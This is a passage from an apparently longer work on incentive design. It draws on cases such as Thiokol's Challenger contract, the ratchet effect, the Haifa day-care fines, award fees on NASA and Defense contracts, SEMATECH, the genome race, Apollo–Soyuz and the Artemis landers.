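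Field experiments have found this kind of displacement. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity. Quantity rose and quality fell, most sharply among workers who normally earned a flat wage. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a randomised trial in Kenyan primary schools that gave teachers prizes for their pupils' test scores. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers held more test-preparation sessions but did not set more homework or improve their attendance.

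An employer can split the job, so that one person makes valves for a strong bonus and another checks them for a fixed wage. That costs more, and the checker's effort still isn't measured. Employers more often add measures, but each one then carries less weight. GAO's *NASA Procurement* (2007) describes a contract for running the Jet Propulsion Laboratory that used 96 subfactors to judge the contractor in one year and 108 in the next. If the fee had been spread evenly, only about 1% of it would have depended on each subfactor, and NASA's own guide warned against spreading it so thinly.

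### The booster maker's fee

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart during launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, where rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the gap between steel segments. Morton Thiokol made the boosters' motors. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) includes a short chapter on how NASA paid the company.

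From 1980 to 1983 Thiokol worked for an award fee, and NASA consistently rated it "Excellent-Plus" or "Superior". From July 1983 it had a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract, under which the fee depended strictly on cost. NASA could also deduct money for two things:

| What the contract rewarded or penalised | Amount |
|---|---|
| Low cost | A fee of probably about $75 million by the time of the accident |
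| Late delivery | A deduction of $100,000–200,000 per unit |
| A mission failure that the motor caused | A deduction of $5 million or $10 million, depending on severity |
| Damage to the seals on a flight that otherwise went well | Nothing |

Before the Challenger accident, NASA had seen more than 25 cases in which hot gas eroded an O-ring or blew past it, and the rate had risen since the contract began. None of these cases reduced Thiokol's fee. In 1985, Thiokol engineer Arnold Thompson proposed a short-term repair. He later told the committee that the repair would probably have delayed the hardware by a month or two.

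Suppose a repair made one unit late. Counting only the contract's penalties, the repair was worth the deduction only if it cut the chance of a disaster by one or two percentage points, since $100,000 is 1% of $10 million. Managers who believed the joint was safe would have expected a much smaller benefit. This calculation leaves out the damage an accident would do to the company's reputation, which was surely a stronger reason for care than the $10 million. But even the largest deduction would have left Thiokol with most of its fee, and its chairman was unwilling to accept the full penalty for Challenger.

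The contract for preparing shuttles for launch had a similar imbalance. The contractor could earn up to 14% of the contract's value through the incentive fee, which rewarded low costs and successful flights, but at most 1% through the award fee, which let NASA take account of the company's safety record.

The committee concluded that, unless there was a major failure, virtually all the financial incentives favoured low cost and on-time delivery. It did not suggest that anyone would knowingly launch an unsafe shuttle. It thought both NASA and Thiokol had misjudged the danger, and that rewards for performance would have given Thiokol a far stronger reason to fix a problem that had dragged on for years. It blamed NASA, which had written the contract and approved the design, more than it blamed Thiokol for collecting the money.

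The fee was a contributing cause at most. The committee mainly blamed poor technical judgement over several years, made worse by NASA's drive to reach 24 flights a year, which Congress and the White House had encouraged. By 1986 NASA also had 71% fewer staff working on safety, reliability and quality than in 1970. Under those conditions, a better contract might not have changed the decision to launch.

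Robert Thompson, a vice-president of another shuttle contractor, McDonnell Douglas, told the committee that larger safety incentives might sharpen a company's attention but could not really buy safety. Penalizing near misses also gives a company a reason to hide them. That risk was smaller with the boosters, because ships recovered them from the sea after each launch and NASA could inspect the seals itself.

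### Targets that rise after good results

Managers who beat a target often get a higher one the next year. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Martin Weitzman (1980) modelled it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, using Soviet planning as his main example.

Suppose a factory manager receives 1 for every unit of output above a target and loses 1 for every unit below it. Effort of *e* produces *e* units and costs the manager *e*²/2, so with a fixed target the manager does best by choosing an effort of 1. Now suppose the planners move next year's target part of the way towards this year's output, and the manager values a payment next year at 0.9 of the same payment today.

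| Share of the gap that goes into next year's target | Manager's effort |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| All of it | 0.10 |

In the last row, an extra unit earns 1 this year but raises next year's target by 1, which costs the manager 0.9 in today's terms, so only 0.1 of the bonus is left as an incentive. In general, if *λ* is the share of the gap and *δ* the weight on next year, the bonus keeps a fraction (1 − *δ*)/(1 − *δ* + *δλ*) of its strength as an incentive. Patient managers therefore respond least to the bonus, whereas in the repeated token game patience supports cooperation.

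Planners could restore full effort by raising the bonus, but in the 50% case it would have to be 5.5 times as large. A bonus that large would also make it much more tempting to report false output or neglect quality.

For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers who had emigrated. They described keeping a "safety factor" of hidden capacity and materials. They also described avoiding results so good that the next plan would be out of reach, since planners commonly set targets by raising the level a factory had already achieved. Their memories can't show how much output was lost, but they match the model's prediction of what managers would do.

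Soviet theorists worked on the problem too, and Novikov traces their work to 1969, when Vladimir Burkov proposed the "fair play principle". Planners following it give each factory the plan that would suit it best if its report about itself were true, so the factory has nothing to gain by misreporting. In the 1980s a group in Kazakhstan used planning rules of this kind in non-ferrous metal plants. But the ratchet remains if planners can use one year's honest report against the factory the next year. The theorists also studied "farsighted" factories, which take later plans into account.

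The ratchet depends on managers being unable to move to another employer. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found that workers held back substantially in laboratory labour markets without competition. This nearly stopped once firms or workers had to compete for partners, because a firm that raised its demands could lose its best workers to another.

A principal can also promise not to change a target for several years, but the promise is hard to keep if the target turns out to be far too easy. In August 1994 Britain's electricity regulator set limits on what regional distribution companies could charge for the next five years. He reopened the decision the following March, after a takeover battle had shown how much cash one of the companies could hand to its shareholders. Moving managers to new posts before their targets are raised also weakens the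 ratchet, but a manager who is about to leave has less reason to look after the machines.

Targets can also shift to match performance. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), the US military's F/A-22 fighter programme had revised its official targets 14 times. When a late project gets a later deadline, the company has less to fear from the next delay, and anyone who judges the project against the new plan will find it on schedule.

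### When a fine replaces a duty

*A Fine is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with their children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parent was more than ten minutes late. The other four centres had no fine.

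Lateness in the six centres rose over the following weeks and settled at roughly twice its earlier level. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but parents kept coming late as often as they had under the fine. The four centres without a fine showed no comparable change.

The popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. This fits the fact that lateness did not fall when the fine ended. But Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents had not known what the centre might do if they came late. In this account, parents learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was cheap, and they still knew this after the fine ended. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

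The study effectively compared only six centres with four, because parents in the same centre could copy one another. The fine was also small compared with the monthly fees of 1,400 shekels. A fine of 200 shekels would probably have got most parents to arrive on time, whatever its effect on their sense of duty.

Evidence on whether payment discourages blood donation is mixed. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, invited people in Sweden to take the health examination that new donors need. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% when offered about $7, and 53% when they could pass the money to charity. Payment made no clear difference among men. But Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2013), in *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations*, reviewed field evidence on real donations and reported that 18 of 19 different rewards increased them. Payment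 can displace a sense of duty, but whether it does seems to depend on the size of the payment, the setting and the people involved.

One repair is to make a penalty large enough to deter people without relying on guilt, but then it also falls hard on a parent stuck in traffic. Another is to attach disapproval to the penalty. In the Japanese villages, a detective confronted offenders in person and repeat offences brought heavier fines, which may be why the fines did not become an ordinary price for grass. That approach needs people who know each other. Since removing the fine in Haifa did not undo the damage, it is worth testing a new payment in a few places before introducing it everywhere.

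### Officials who depend on the companies they judge

Somebody has to judge work that formulas can't measure well, and an award fee relies on that judgement. Officials review the contractor's work, typically every six months, a board recommends a score, and a more senior official decides how much of the available fee to pay. This should protect the unmeasured parts of a job, and it is the obvious answer to the problem with Thiokol's contract.

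But these judges are rarely independent. GAO notes that the board's members on major weapons programmes generally come from the office that runs the programme. They work with the contractor every week and usually can't replace it. Reporting poor work means reporting that their own programme is in trouble, perhaps just before Congress votes on the budget. The contractor can also present its own assessment to the board and appeal against the score. Generous scores avoid these difficulties, at the taxpayer's expense.

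For its 2005 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) drew a random sample of 93 of the Defense Department's 597 large award-fee and incentive-fee contracts. It estimated that the typical award-fee contract had paid 90% of the available fee, and that award fees totaled about $8 billion. Across 572 evaluation periods in the sample, the median payment was 93% of the available fee. GAO estimated that contractors received 70% or less in only 9% of periods and nothing in 1%.

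| Programme | Growth in development cost | Share of available award fee paid |
|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter (cancelled in 2004) | 41% | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47% | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 30% | 100% |
| SBIRS High missile-warning satellites | 99.5% | 74% |

The Joint Strike Fighter's 100% is partly the result of *rollover*, which moves fees a contractor failed to earn into a later period, when it can try again. About half of the award-fee contracts used rollover, giving contractors a second chance at an estimated $669 million. Officials defended it as a way to keep some leverage, but it weakened the threat of losing the fee, since a poor score only postponed the money. Congress later cut the Joint Strike Fighter's budget for one year by almost $65 million because of such fees, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*.

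Officials may have accurately scored the wrong things, so high scores alone don't prove that they were too close to the companies. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half the award fee, or $28 million, depended on management matters such as how responsive the company was and how good its proposals were. A company can score well on these and still deliver the ship late. GAO ruled out careless administration as the main cause, since most contracts had trained board members and designated monitors. But earlier research it reviewed found that many officials started from the full fee and looked for reasons to deduct, when they should have started from zero.

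NASA had already tried to fix these problems. After internal reviews in the early 1990s, it barred rollover on service contracts, gave cost control at least a quarter of the weight in contracts with explicit weights, and allowed earlier payments to be taken back after a final evaluation. GAO's 2007 review of NASA's ten largest award-fee contracts still found that the agency had paid between 80% and 99% of the maximum fee, almost $1 billion in total. NASA paid 97% on a data system for Earth observation that finished more than two years late and cost $1.2 billion instead of $766 million. GAO did not determine who was to blame for each overrun, so it did not call any particular fee unjustified. Some delays, such as those to the International Space Station, came partly from the shuttle and from foreign partners.

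### Fees on the Space Launch System

Better evidence comes from the Space Launch System, NASA's new Moon rocket for the Artemis programme, because auditors scored the same work by the same criteria as NASA's own board. In 2012 Boeing won a contract to build two core stages for the rocket, and the contract was later expanded to include a more powerful upper stage. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Stages Contract* (2018) found that Boeing had received $323 million, or 90% of the available award and incentive fees. By then the first core stage was two and a half years late.

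The auditors accepted NASA's scores up to mid-2014 but not the ones after that:

| Period | NASA's score | Auditors' score | Award fee paid ($ million) | Amount the auditors questioned ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 – February 2015 | 79 | 50 | 39.5 | 14.5 |
| March – October 2015 | 90 | 75 | 35.5 | 5.9 |
| November 2015 – September 2016 | 93 | 50 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| October 2016 – September 2017 | 86 | Under 50 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

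Including smaller sums for work on joining the rocket's parts together, the questioned fees came to nearly $64 million. The auditors blamed the scoring and found nothing wrong with the criteria. Under the rules of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the official who oversaw the contract's technical monitors should have given the board her own rating. Instead, she passed on lists of strengths and weaknesses, and the contract's supervisor and the contracting officer, who were further from the hardware, recommended the scores.

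The auditors worked with hindsight, and not every delay was Boeing's fault, since a tornado in 2017 held up the factory for two months. Still, they were applying NASA's own standard, and a score of 86 is hard to reconcile with a year in which costs ran more than 10% over plan and the core stage slipped by 14 months. NASA accepted six of the seven recommendations but rejected the one to have technical staff give ratings again. When GAO criticised this contract and the Orion spacecraft contract in 2019, SpaceNews noted that NASA's reply was unusually strong.

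NASA's reliance on these suppliers looked set to grow. Its Office of Inspector General reported that the agency was preparing to buy five to ten later rockets, without competition, from a joint venture of Boeing and Northrop Grumman, the booster maker. In *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Booster and Engine Contracts* (2023), the office's auditors questioned $24.5 million that NASA had paid Northrop Grumman to settle a dispute about award fees, and described the procurement staff at Marshall as too few and too inexperienced. In August 2024 auditors urged NASA to penalise Boeing financially for repeated quality failures. FLYING's *NASA Investigation Finds Boeing Hindering Americans' Return to Moon* reports that NASA declined, arguing that such penalties would go against the contract, and relied on the award fee instead.

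NASA's ratings eventually became harsher. It rated Boeing "unsatisfactory" for the period ending in May 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026). But the upper stage had originally been due in March 2021, and the value of that work had since doubled to almost $2 billion. NASA rated Dynetics, which was building an adapter for the rocket, "very good" in 2024, the year NASA says the company's serious problems began, and "unsatisfactory" in 2025. Early in 2026 NASA announced plans to cancel or repurpose both systems, along with a new launch tower and a module for a station in lunar orbit. The four contracts had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion. NASA's changes to the requirements caused part of that growth, so lower fees could not have prevented all of it.

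### Repairing the award fee

The most direct fix is to tie the fee to a result that officials can't reinterpret. Boeing had received 95% of the available award fee on the Airborne Laser, an aircraft meant to shoot down missiles, despite rising costs and delays. In 2002 the Defense Department made the fee depend on a successful demonstration by December 2004. Boeing missed the deadline and got none of the $73.6 million. But the new terms didn't keep the programme's costs down. In May 2004 the department raised the contract's cost ceiling from about $2 billion to $3.6 billion and extended the work by more than three years. An all-or-nothing fee also stops motivating people once success is out of reach, like the threshold scheme for the four partners.

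A formula based on cost at least reduces the fee automatically when costs run over. About half of the 27 incentive-fee contracts in GAO's sample exceeded their target price or were likely to, so the formula did little to control spending, but it did keep contractors from collecting a full fee for an overrun.

Some contracts let the buyer recover fees if defects appear later. One contract for intercontinental missiles did, and NASA's rules let the agency do the same on contracts for finished products. But officials who are reluctant to give a low score are likely to be just as reluctant to ask for the money back. NASA ultimately paid more than 90% of the fee on all three product contracts that GAO reviewed.

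A fixed price removes the need to judge the company's performance and makes the company pay for overruns. NASA tried this in 2021 with a $1.3 billion contract for Northrop Grumman's module for the lunar station. In 2024 it converted this to a $1.8 billion contract that repaid costs and added an award fee, because it had found a fixed price too difficult to administer on a development project. NASA had made a major change by deciding to launch the module attached to another part of the station, and had set a launch date with less than a 1% chance of being met, according to its own schedule analyses.

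Officials from outside the programme, or ones who rotate every few years, would have less reason to protect it. But they would know less about the work than Marshall's engineers did in the 1960s, and might have to rely on what the company tells them. NASA's inspector general recommended a simpler step in *NASA's Management of Space Launch System Program Costs and Contracts* (2020). Where NASA has staff at a contractor's site, it should clearly assign some of them to monitor and report on the work. The booster contract had no such monitor, although Apollo had placed one in every main contractor's plant. The cost of administration is not the obstacle, since NASA's guide estimated that running an award fee for five years would cost about $387,000, less than 0.04% of a billion-dollar contract.

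### Evidence that would show drift early

Scores that hardly vary are the easiest warning sign to spot. If contractors earn more than 70% of the fee in nine evaluations out of ten, on programmes that range from good to disastrous, the scores do not distinguish good work from bad. Anyone with the payment records could have seen this years before GAO did, but the Defense Department did not compile them.

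It also helps to compare the paid measure with one that doesn't affect anyone's pay, as the Kenyan researchers did with a second set of exams. In July 2018 a NASA technical monitor found the first core stage 48% complete, when the plan called for 83%. Only 35–57% of scheduled tasks were finishing on time. This wasn't visible in Boeing's cost reports, because they combined both core stages and the upper stage on one line. A separate line for each product would have shown the gap earlier, and the auditors have repeatedly asked for this.

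Costs have to be compared with the original plan. In December 2017 NASA removed almost $1 billion of costs from the total it measures against its commitment to Congress but left the commitment unchanged, which made the overrun look smaller. The sign of a ratchet is output that clusters just above the target year after year, or that jumps when a manager is about to leave. The effect of a fine shows in whether behaviour improves or worsens in the first few weeks, compared with places that have no fine.

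Near misses are valuable because they come before the disaster. Thiokol's O-ring damage was becoming more frequent while its expected fee stayed near the maximum, and comparing the two records would have shown the problem in 1985. But writing such a warning sign into the contract gives the company a reason to make the sign look better without fixing the problem. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. A buyer therefore has reason to keep some measures out of the fee formula and to have people with no stake in the programme collect them.

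## Rivals in shared projects

NASA found it hard to penalise Boeing for poor work on the Space Launch System partly because nobody else was building one. A buyer with two suppliers can switch if one does poor work, but rivals repeat each other's work and hide what they learn. In the four arrangements below, rivals shared part of a project and kept the rest to themselves.

| | SEMATECH, from 1987 | Human genome, 1990–2003 | Apollo–Soyuz, 1975 | Artemis landers, 2026 |
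|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | American chip makers | Public laboratories, and the company Celera | The American and Soviet governments | SpaceX and Blue Origin |
| Shared | Research on how to make chips | The public laboratories' data; later, credit with Celera | A docking standard and one flight | NASA's test facilities and crew capsule |
| Kept apart | Chip designs, sales and most research | Celera's data | Rockets, spacecraft and control centres | Landers and rockets |
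| Who paid | Members and the Defense Department, about half each | Governments and a charity; Celera's investors and customers | Each government, for its own hardware | NASA, at a fixed price; the companies, for the rest |
| What held it together | Compulsory fees and early access to results | Grant conditions; political pressure | Neither side could dock alone | Payment by milestone and hope of later missions |

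### SEMATECH's fees and head starts

Japanese companies rapidly increased their share of the world chip market in the early 1980s. In 1987 fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, responded by forming a research consortium called SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". The Defense Department, worried about depending on foreign chips, paid about half of the $200 million annual budget. SEMATECH worked on production methods, and its by-laws barred it from selling chips. The members kept competing with each other and did most of their research in-house.

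According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $20 million therefore paid 5%, and one with sales of $5 billion paid 0.3%. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the fee or spare their best engineers for a year. Any member could leave after giving two years' notice.

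The fixed fee kept members from free riding on each other, but a company could still stay out and wait for the results. SEMATECH therefore gave members a head start, a selective incentive in Olson's sense. Equipment makers that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and other American firms had to wait two years for a licence to use its findings. Equipment makers objected to losing customers, and SEMATECH suspended the one-year rule in 1991. Members kept only the right to receive new machines six to nine months early.

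The members also compared their factories without exposing their weaknesses. According to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, they pooled about 50 performance measures anonymously, so each company could recognise only its own figures. One member found it was paying the most for electricity and used the data to negotiate a lower rate.

The government gave grants without fixed technical targets, so the companies could change the programme as they learned. They soon moved money from SEMATECH's own experiments to the firms that supplied their equipment. Spending on those firms rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that this was not the research they had joined for. SEMATECH also put $75 million into GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuit patterns,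 but GCA still closed.

### Did SEMATECH add research or save money?

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of what members gained. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, the consortium binds members to pay for research they would otherwise leave to others, so their total spending rises. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop repeating each other's experiments, so their spending falls.

They compared 71 American firms between 1970 and 1993. The data covered companies whose main business was chips, so they included only six of the fourteen members. Members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while non-members' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. After allowing for each firm's age, its usual level of spending and conditions in each year, they estimated that membership had cut research spending by about 1.4% of sales, or about $300 million a year on the members'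 1991 sales of $20.7 billion. Because that figure already counts the members' fees as research spending, total spending would still have fallen by about $200 million after including the government's $100 million.

Irwin and Klenow concluded that the members were mainly sharing research. They added that sharing does not justify a subsidy, because companies that save money by pooling research already have an incentive to do so without one.

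The estimate is uncertain because companies chose whether to join, and some may have joined because they already planned to spend less. It also measures members' spending only relative to non-members' spending. If SEMATECH drove outsiders to spend more to catch up, the data would look much the same as if members had spent less.

Flamm and Wang (2003) reran the analysis in *SEMATECH Revisited* and found further problems. One published estimate, a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been 0.01, although a version that gave larger firms more weight still showed a fall of 1.53. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make or design semiconductors. When they added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, the estimates became less precise and changed with the choice of firms and years. They accepted only that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced members' spending somewhat.

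They also disputed the argument about the subsidy. Suppose two companies each need to spend 6 on preliminary research and 5 on a product that would bring in 10. Neither starts, because it would spend 11 to earn 10. If they share the preliminary research, each spends 8 and gains 2, and total research spending rises from 0 to 16. So a fall in spending would not show that shared research replaces private research in every project, nor would a rise show that companies had overcome free riding.

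SEMATECH's contribution to the recovery of American chip makers is even harder to measure, because the dollar fell, the United States signed a trade agreement with Japan, and demand shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors, all at about the same time.

The members' decisions are better evidence that they valued the work. After public funding ended in 1996, they paid more than they had before. SEMATECH therefore met the participation constraint without a subsidy, at least for the companies that stayed, though this does not show whether it would have started without one. It later admitted foreign companies, which made up 5 of its 13 members by the early 2000s, so it outlasted the national rivalry that had led to its creation.

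### Releasing the human genome every day

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a publicly funded effort to read all of the roughly three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China eventually took part. They competed for grants and credit and to find disease genes, and in the early 1990s organisers worried that scientists were becoming less willing to share data with each other.

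In February 1996 about fifty scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the main phase of the Human Genome Project. They agreed that laboratories should put any new human DNA sequence longer than about 1,000 letters into public databases within a day. Scientists normally released data only when they published a paper, often months or years later.

*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily-release rule to biologists who studied the tiny worm *C. elegans*. John Sulston and Robert Waterston had led the sequencing of its DNA and found that rapid sharing let laboratories check each other's work and see what remained to be done. The Bermuda group also set up a public index where each laboratory declared which region it meant to sequence, so that two teams would not do the same one. Some delegates feared that daily release would fill the databases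 with errors, but many wanted to keep companies from patenting genes. The principles, archived at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, were also meant to stop the large centres from gaining a "privileged position" in the use of the data.

A laboratory that held its data back for a few months could have searched for valuable genes before anyone else, so the agreement to share data quickly needed enforcing. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90% of the human sequencing. Laboratories depended on them for their next grant and could expect a bad mark if they broke the rule. Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to policies that encouraged researchers to commercialise publicly funded work. Laboratories gave up exclusive use of their data, but later revisions protected their claim to publish the main analysis of it, which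 let them keep much of the scientific credit.

### Celera and the timetable

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter launched Celera, a company that planned to sequence the whole genome within three years. According to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, Venter meant to sell access to the data and seek patents on some of the genes. The Bermuda rule helped Celera because it could download the public laboratories' results and combine them with its own, while they had no such access to Celera's data.

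The public project then brought its dates forward twice:

| Plan | Rough draft | Complete sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | None planned | 2005 |
| Late 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| Early 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What happened | Announced June 2000, published February 2001 | April 2003 |

The Human Genome Project's leaders did not credit the race with Celera for the project's earlier completion date. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *U.S. Human Genome Project 5-Year Research Goals 1998-2003* attributes this to better technology, experience from pilot projects and the work of foreign partners. Progress Educational Trust's *human genome project ahead of schedule* reports that some researchers thought competition had also brought the draft forward. The Wellcome Trust was already considering a request for faster sequencing when news of Celera broke, so some of the acceleration would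 probably have happened without the competition.

The argument that the race helped is strongest for the draft. The draft did little to speed up the near-perfect sequence the project had been aiming for, but it put most of the genome in the public domain early. That mattered far more because a company was about to claim parts of it.

By 2000 the two sides were quarrelling openly over credit, accuracy and access to data. President Clinton wrote to his science adviser, "Fix it…make these guys work together," according to TIME's *The Race Is Over* (2000). Ari Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's part of the project, brought Venter together with Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part. On 26 June 2000 Collins and Venter joined Clinton at the White House to announce their drafts together.

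The two sides agreed to make the announcement on the same date and share the credit, but not to share their data. Each published its own draft in a different journal the following February. In *Reflections on the 20th Anniversary of the First Publication*, Venter still describes the announcement as marking a project that a relatively small company team had finished in nine months. Declaring a tie suited both sides, because further fighting over who had won would have damaged their reputations without advancing the science.

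### What Celera's temporary rights cost

Celera stopped sequencing in 2001, but it kept control of its data on the genes the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use those data free for non-commercial research. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Buyers knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but they did not want to wait.

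Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this episode to measure how such rights affect later research. Celera controlled 1,682 of 27,882 genes for a year or two. The table compares Celera's genes with others sequenced in 2001.

| By 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of papers linking the gene to a trait or disease | 1.2 | 2.1 |
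| Share of genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Part of this gap arose because public laboratories had started with genes of known medical importance, which left Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore also followed each gene over time and found that the number of papers rose in the first year after it became public. She then compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project released in 2002 with the 635 it released in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict a gene's group, so the comparison is close to a fair test. Scientists' knowledge of the genes released later remained about a year behind. Across her tests, Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by about 20–30%.

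In principle, a licence should have prevented the loss, since Celera and a company with a useful idea could both gain from a deal. But a company that expects to negotiate only after developing its idea may decide not to develop it. Suppose a diagnostic test costs 6 to develop and would earn 10. If the two sides negotiate beforehand, they can split the gain of 4. If they negotiate afterwards, the developer has already spent the 6, and Celera can ask for half of the 10. The developer would then lose 1, so a developer who expects this never starts. Celera's licences seem usually to have come after the research.

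Williams did not try to judge whether the world would have been better off without Celera, because its entry may also have sped up the sequencing of every other gene. Celera held 1,047 genes for one year and 635 for two, a total of 2,317 gene-years. If each gene-year delayed later research on that gene by a year, the loss was roughly equivalent to delaying all 27,882 genes by one month, so finishing the whole genome a month sooner would have made up for it. The race probably brought the genome forward by more than that, although this calculation treats all genes as equally valuable and ignores the expense of sequencing much of the genome twice.

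A government or charity might have kept the benefits of the race and avoided the later loss by paying Celera a lump sum in 2001 to release its gene sequences at once. Agreeing on a price would have been difficult, and a company that expected such a payment would have had a reason to hold back more data.

### A docking port with no junior partner

When Kennedy proposed a joint Moon landing in 1963, each government still hoped to win the race. In May 1972, after the United States had won, President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed an agreement in Moscow that included a joint flight in Earth orbit. On 17 July 1975 an Apollo spacecraft carrying three astronauts docked with a Soyuz carrying two cosmonauts, and the crews visited each other over the next two days.

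Both governments wanted a public sign that relations were improving. The Soviet Union, which had lost the Moon race, would appear beside the United States as an equal. NASA got a use for a leftover Apollo spacecraft and work for its flight teams, who otherwise had no crewed flights between the end of the last Skylab space station mission in February 1974 and the first Space Shuttle launch in 1981. A common docking system might also let one country rescue the other's crew, an idea that became more persuasive after the Apollo 13 explosion in 1970.

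Each country's existing docking system had a probe on one vehicle that fitted into a cone on the other, so two craft with probes could not dock. One country could have fitted its craft with a cone to match the other's probe, but that would have made it the visibly passive partner and limited which ships could dock with each other.

The engineers instead designed the same docking port for both ships. Each port had a ring with three guide plates around the opening. The active ship pushed its ring forward, while the passive ship kept its ring drawn back. The plates slid between each other and lined up the rings, latches caught, and the active ship pulled the two together until a second set of latches made an airtight seal. Either ship could take the active role. Apollo took it when they first docked, and Soyuz took it when they separated and docked again two days later.

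The two teams agreed on the dimensions of the parts that touched, and then each built its own mechanism. The American one used hydraulics to absorb the shock of contact, and the Soviet one used gears and electric brakes. Neither side needed to reveal how the rest of its spacecraft worked.

Apollo's cabin held pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure, while Soyuz used ordinary air, so astronauts moving straight from one to the other would have risked decompression sickness. NASA built and launched an airlock to connect the two spacecraft, and Soviet engineers lowered the pressure in Soyuz for the flight. Each government paid for its own work, and the United States spent about $250 million.

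Neither country could hardly have been a free rider on the Apollo–Soyuz flight, because it needed both ships, and a country that skimped would have ruined its own result in front of a worldwide television audience. But either government could have withdrawn if relations had soured before 1975.

That is roughly what happened to the next flight. NASA had no more Apollo spacecraft ready to fly, and the Shuttle was years away, so for a long time nothing tied the partners together. In 1977 they agreed to study docking the Shuttle with a Soviet Salyut space station, but relations worsened, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. The Reagan administration let the space agreement lapse in 1982 in response to martial law in Poland.

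The joint flight had also created no coalition like the one behind Apollo. It was a single mission that used mostly existing hardware, so few companies or congressional districts stood to lose when the cooperation ended. The shared docking standard outlasted the partnership. When the Shuttle *Atlantis* became the next American craft to dock with a Russian one, at the Mir station in June 1995, it used a Russian descendant of the 1975 port.

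### Two companies, one landing

NASA is now paying two American companies to build competing landers for Artemis. SpaceX is developing a 52-metre version of its Starship, and Blue Origin is building the 16-metre Blue Moon. In the summer of 2027, the Artemis III crew is due to practise docking NASA's Orion capsule with both landers in Earth orbit. The first landing is planned for early 2028 and the second for late 2028 (Creech, *NASA's Human Landing System*). NASA has not decided which lander will go first and, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk's SpaceX and Jeff Bezos' Blue Origin will face off* (2026), will delay the choice for as long as it can.

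The companies share very little with each other, but both get help from NASA. The agency tests their docking systems, studies how engine exhaust disturbs lunar soil, runs wind-tunnel and thermal tests, and gives crews their basic training. This avoids paying twice for some of the expensive groundwork. Each company still keeps its own design and launches on its own rocket.

NASA wanted two lander suppliers from the beginning. In 2021 Congress gave it only about a quarter of the money it had requested for landers, and NASA chose SpaceX alone, for $2.89 billion. In 2022 NASA added $1.15 billion to SpaceX's contract for another landing, and in 2023 it signed a $3.4 billion contract with Blue Origin. The prices are fixed, so the companies bear their own overruns, and NASA pays them as they reach agreed milestones. Blue Origin, which had asked for about $6 billion in 2021, said it would also spend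 more than $3.4 billion of its own money. Its later offer suggests that a company will bid low to break into a programme where a rival already has a contract, but the two offers covered different work.

The main argument for a second lander is that the two are likely to fail for different reasons. SpaceX still has to show that it can transfer large amounts of super-cold propellant between ships in orbit. Blue Origin's milestones include returning its New Glenn rocket to flight. If each lander independently has a 60% chance of being ready in 2028, the chance that at least one is ready is 84%. A landing also requires Orion, its rocket and the spacesuits. If there is an 80% chance that all of those are ready, the second lander raises the chance of a landing that year from 48% to 67%.

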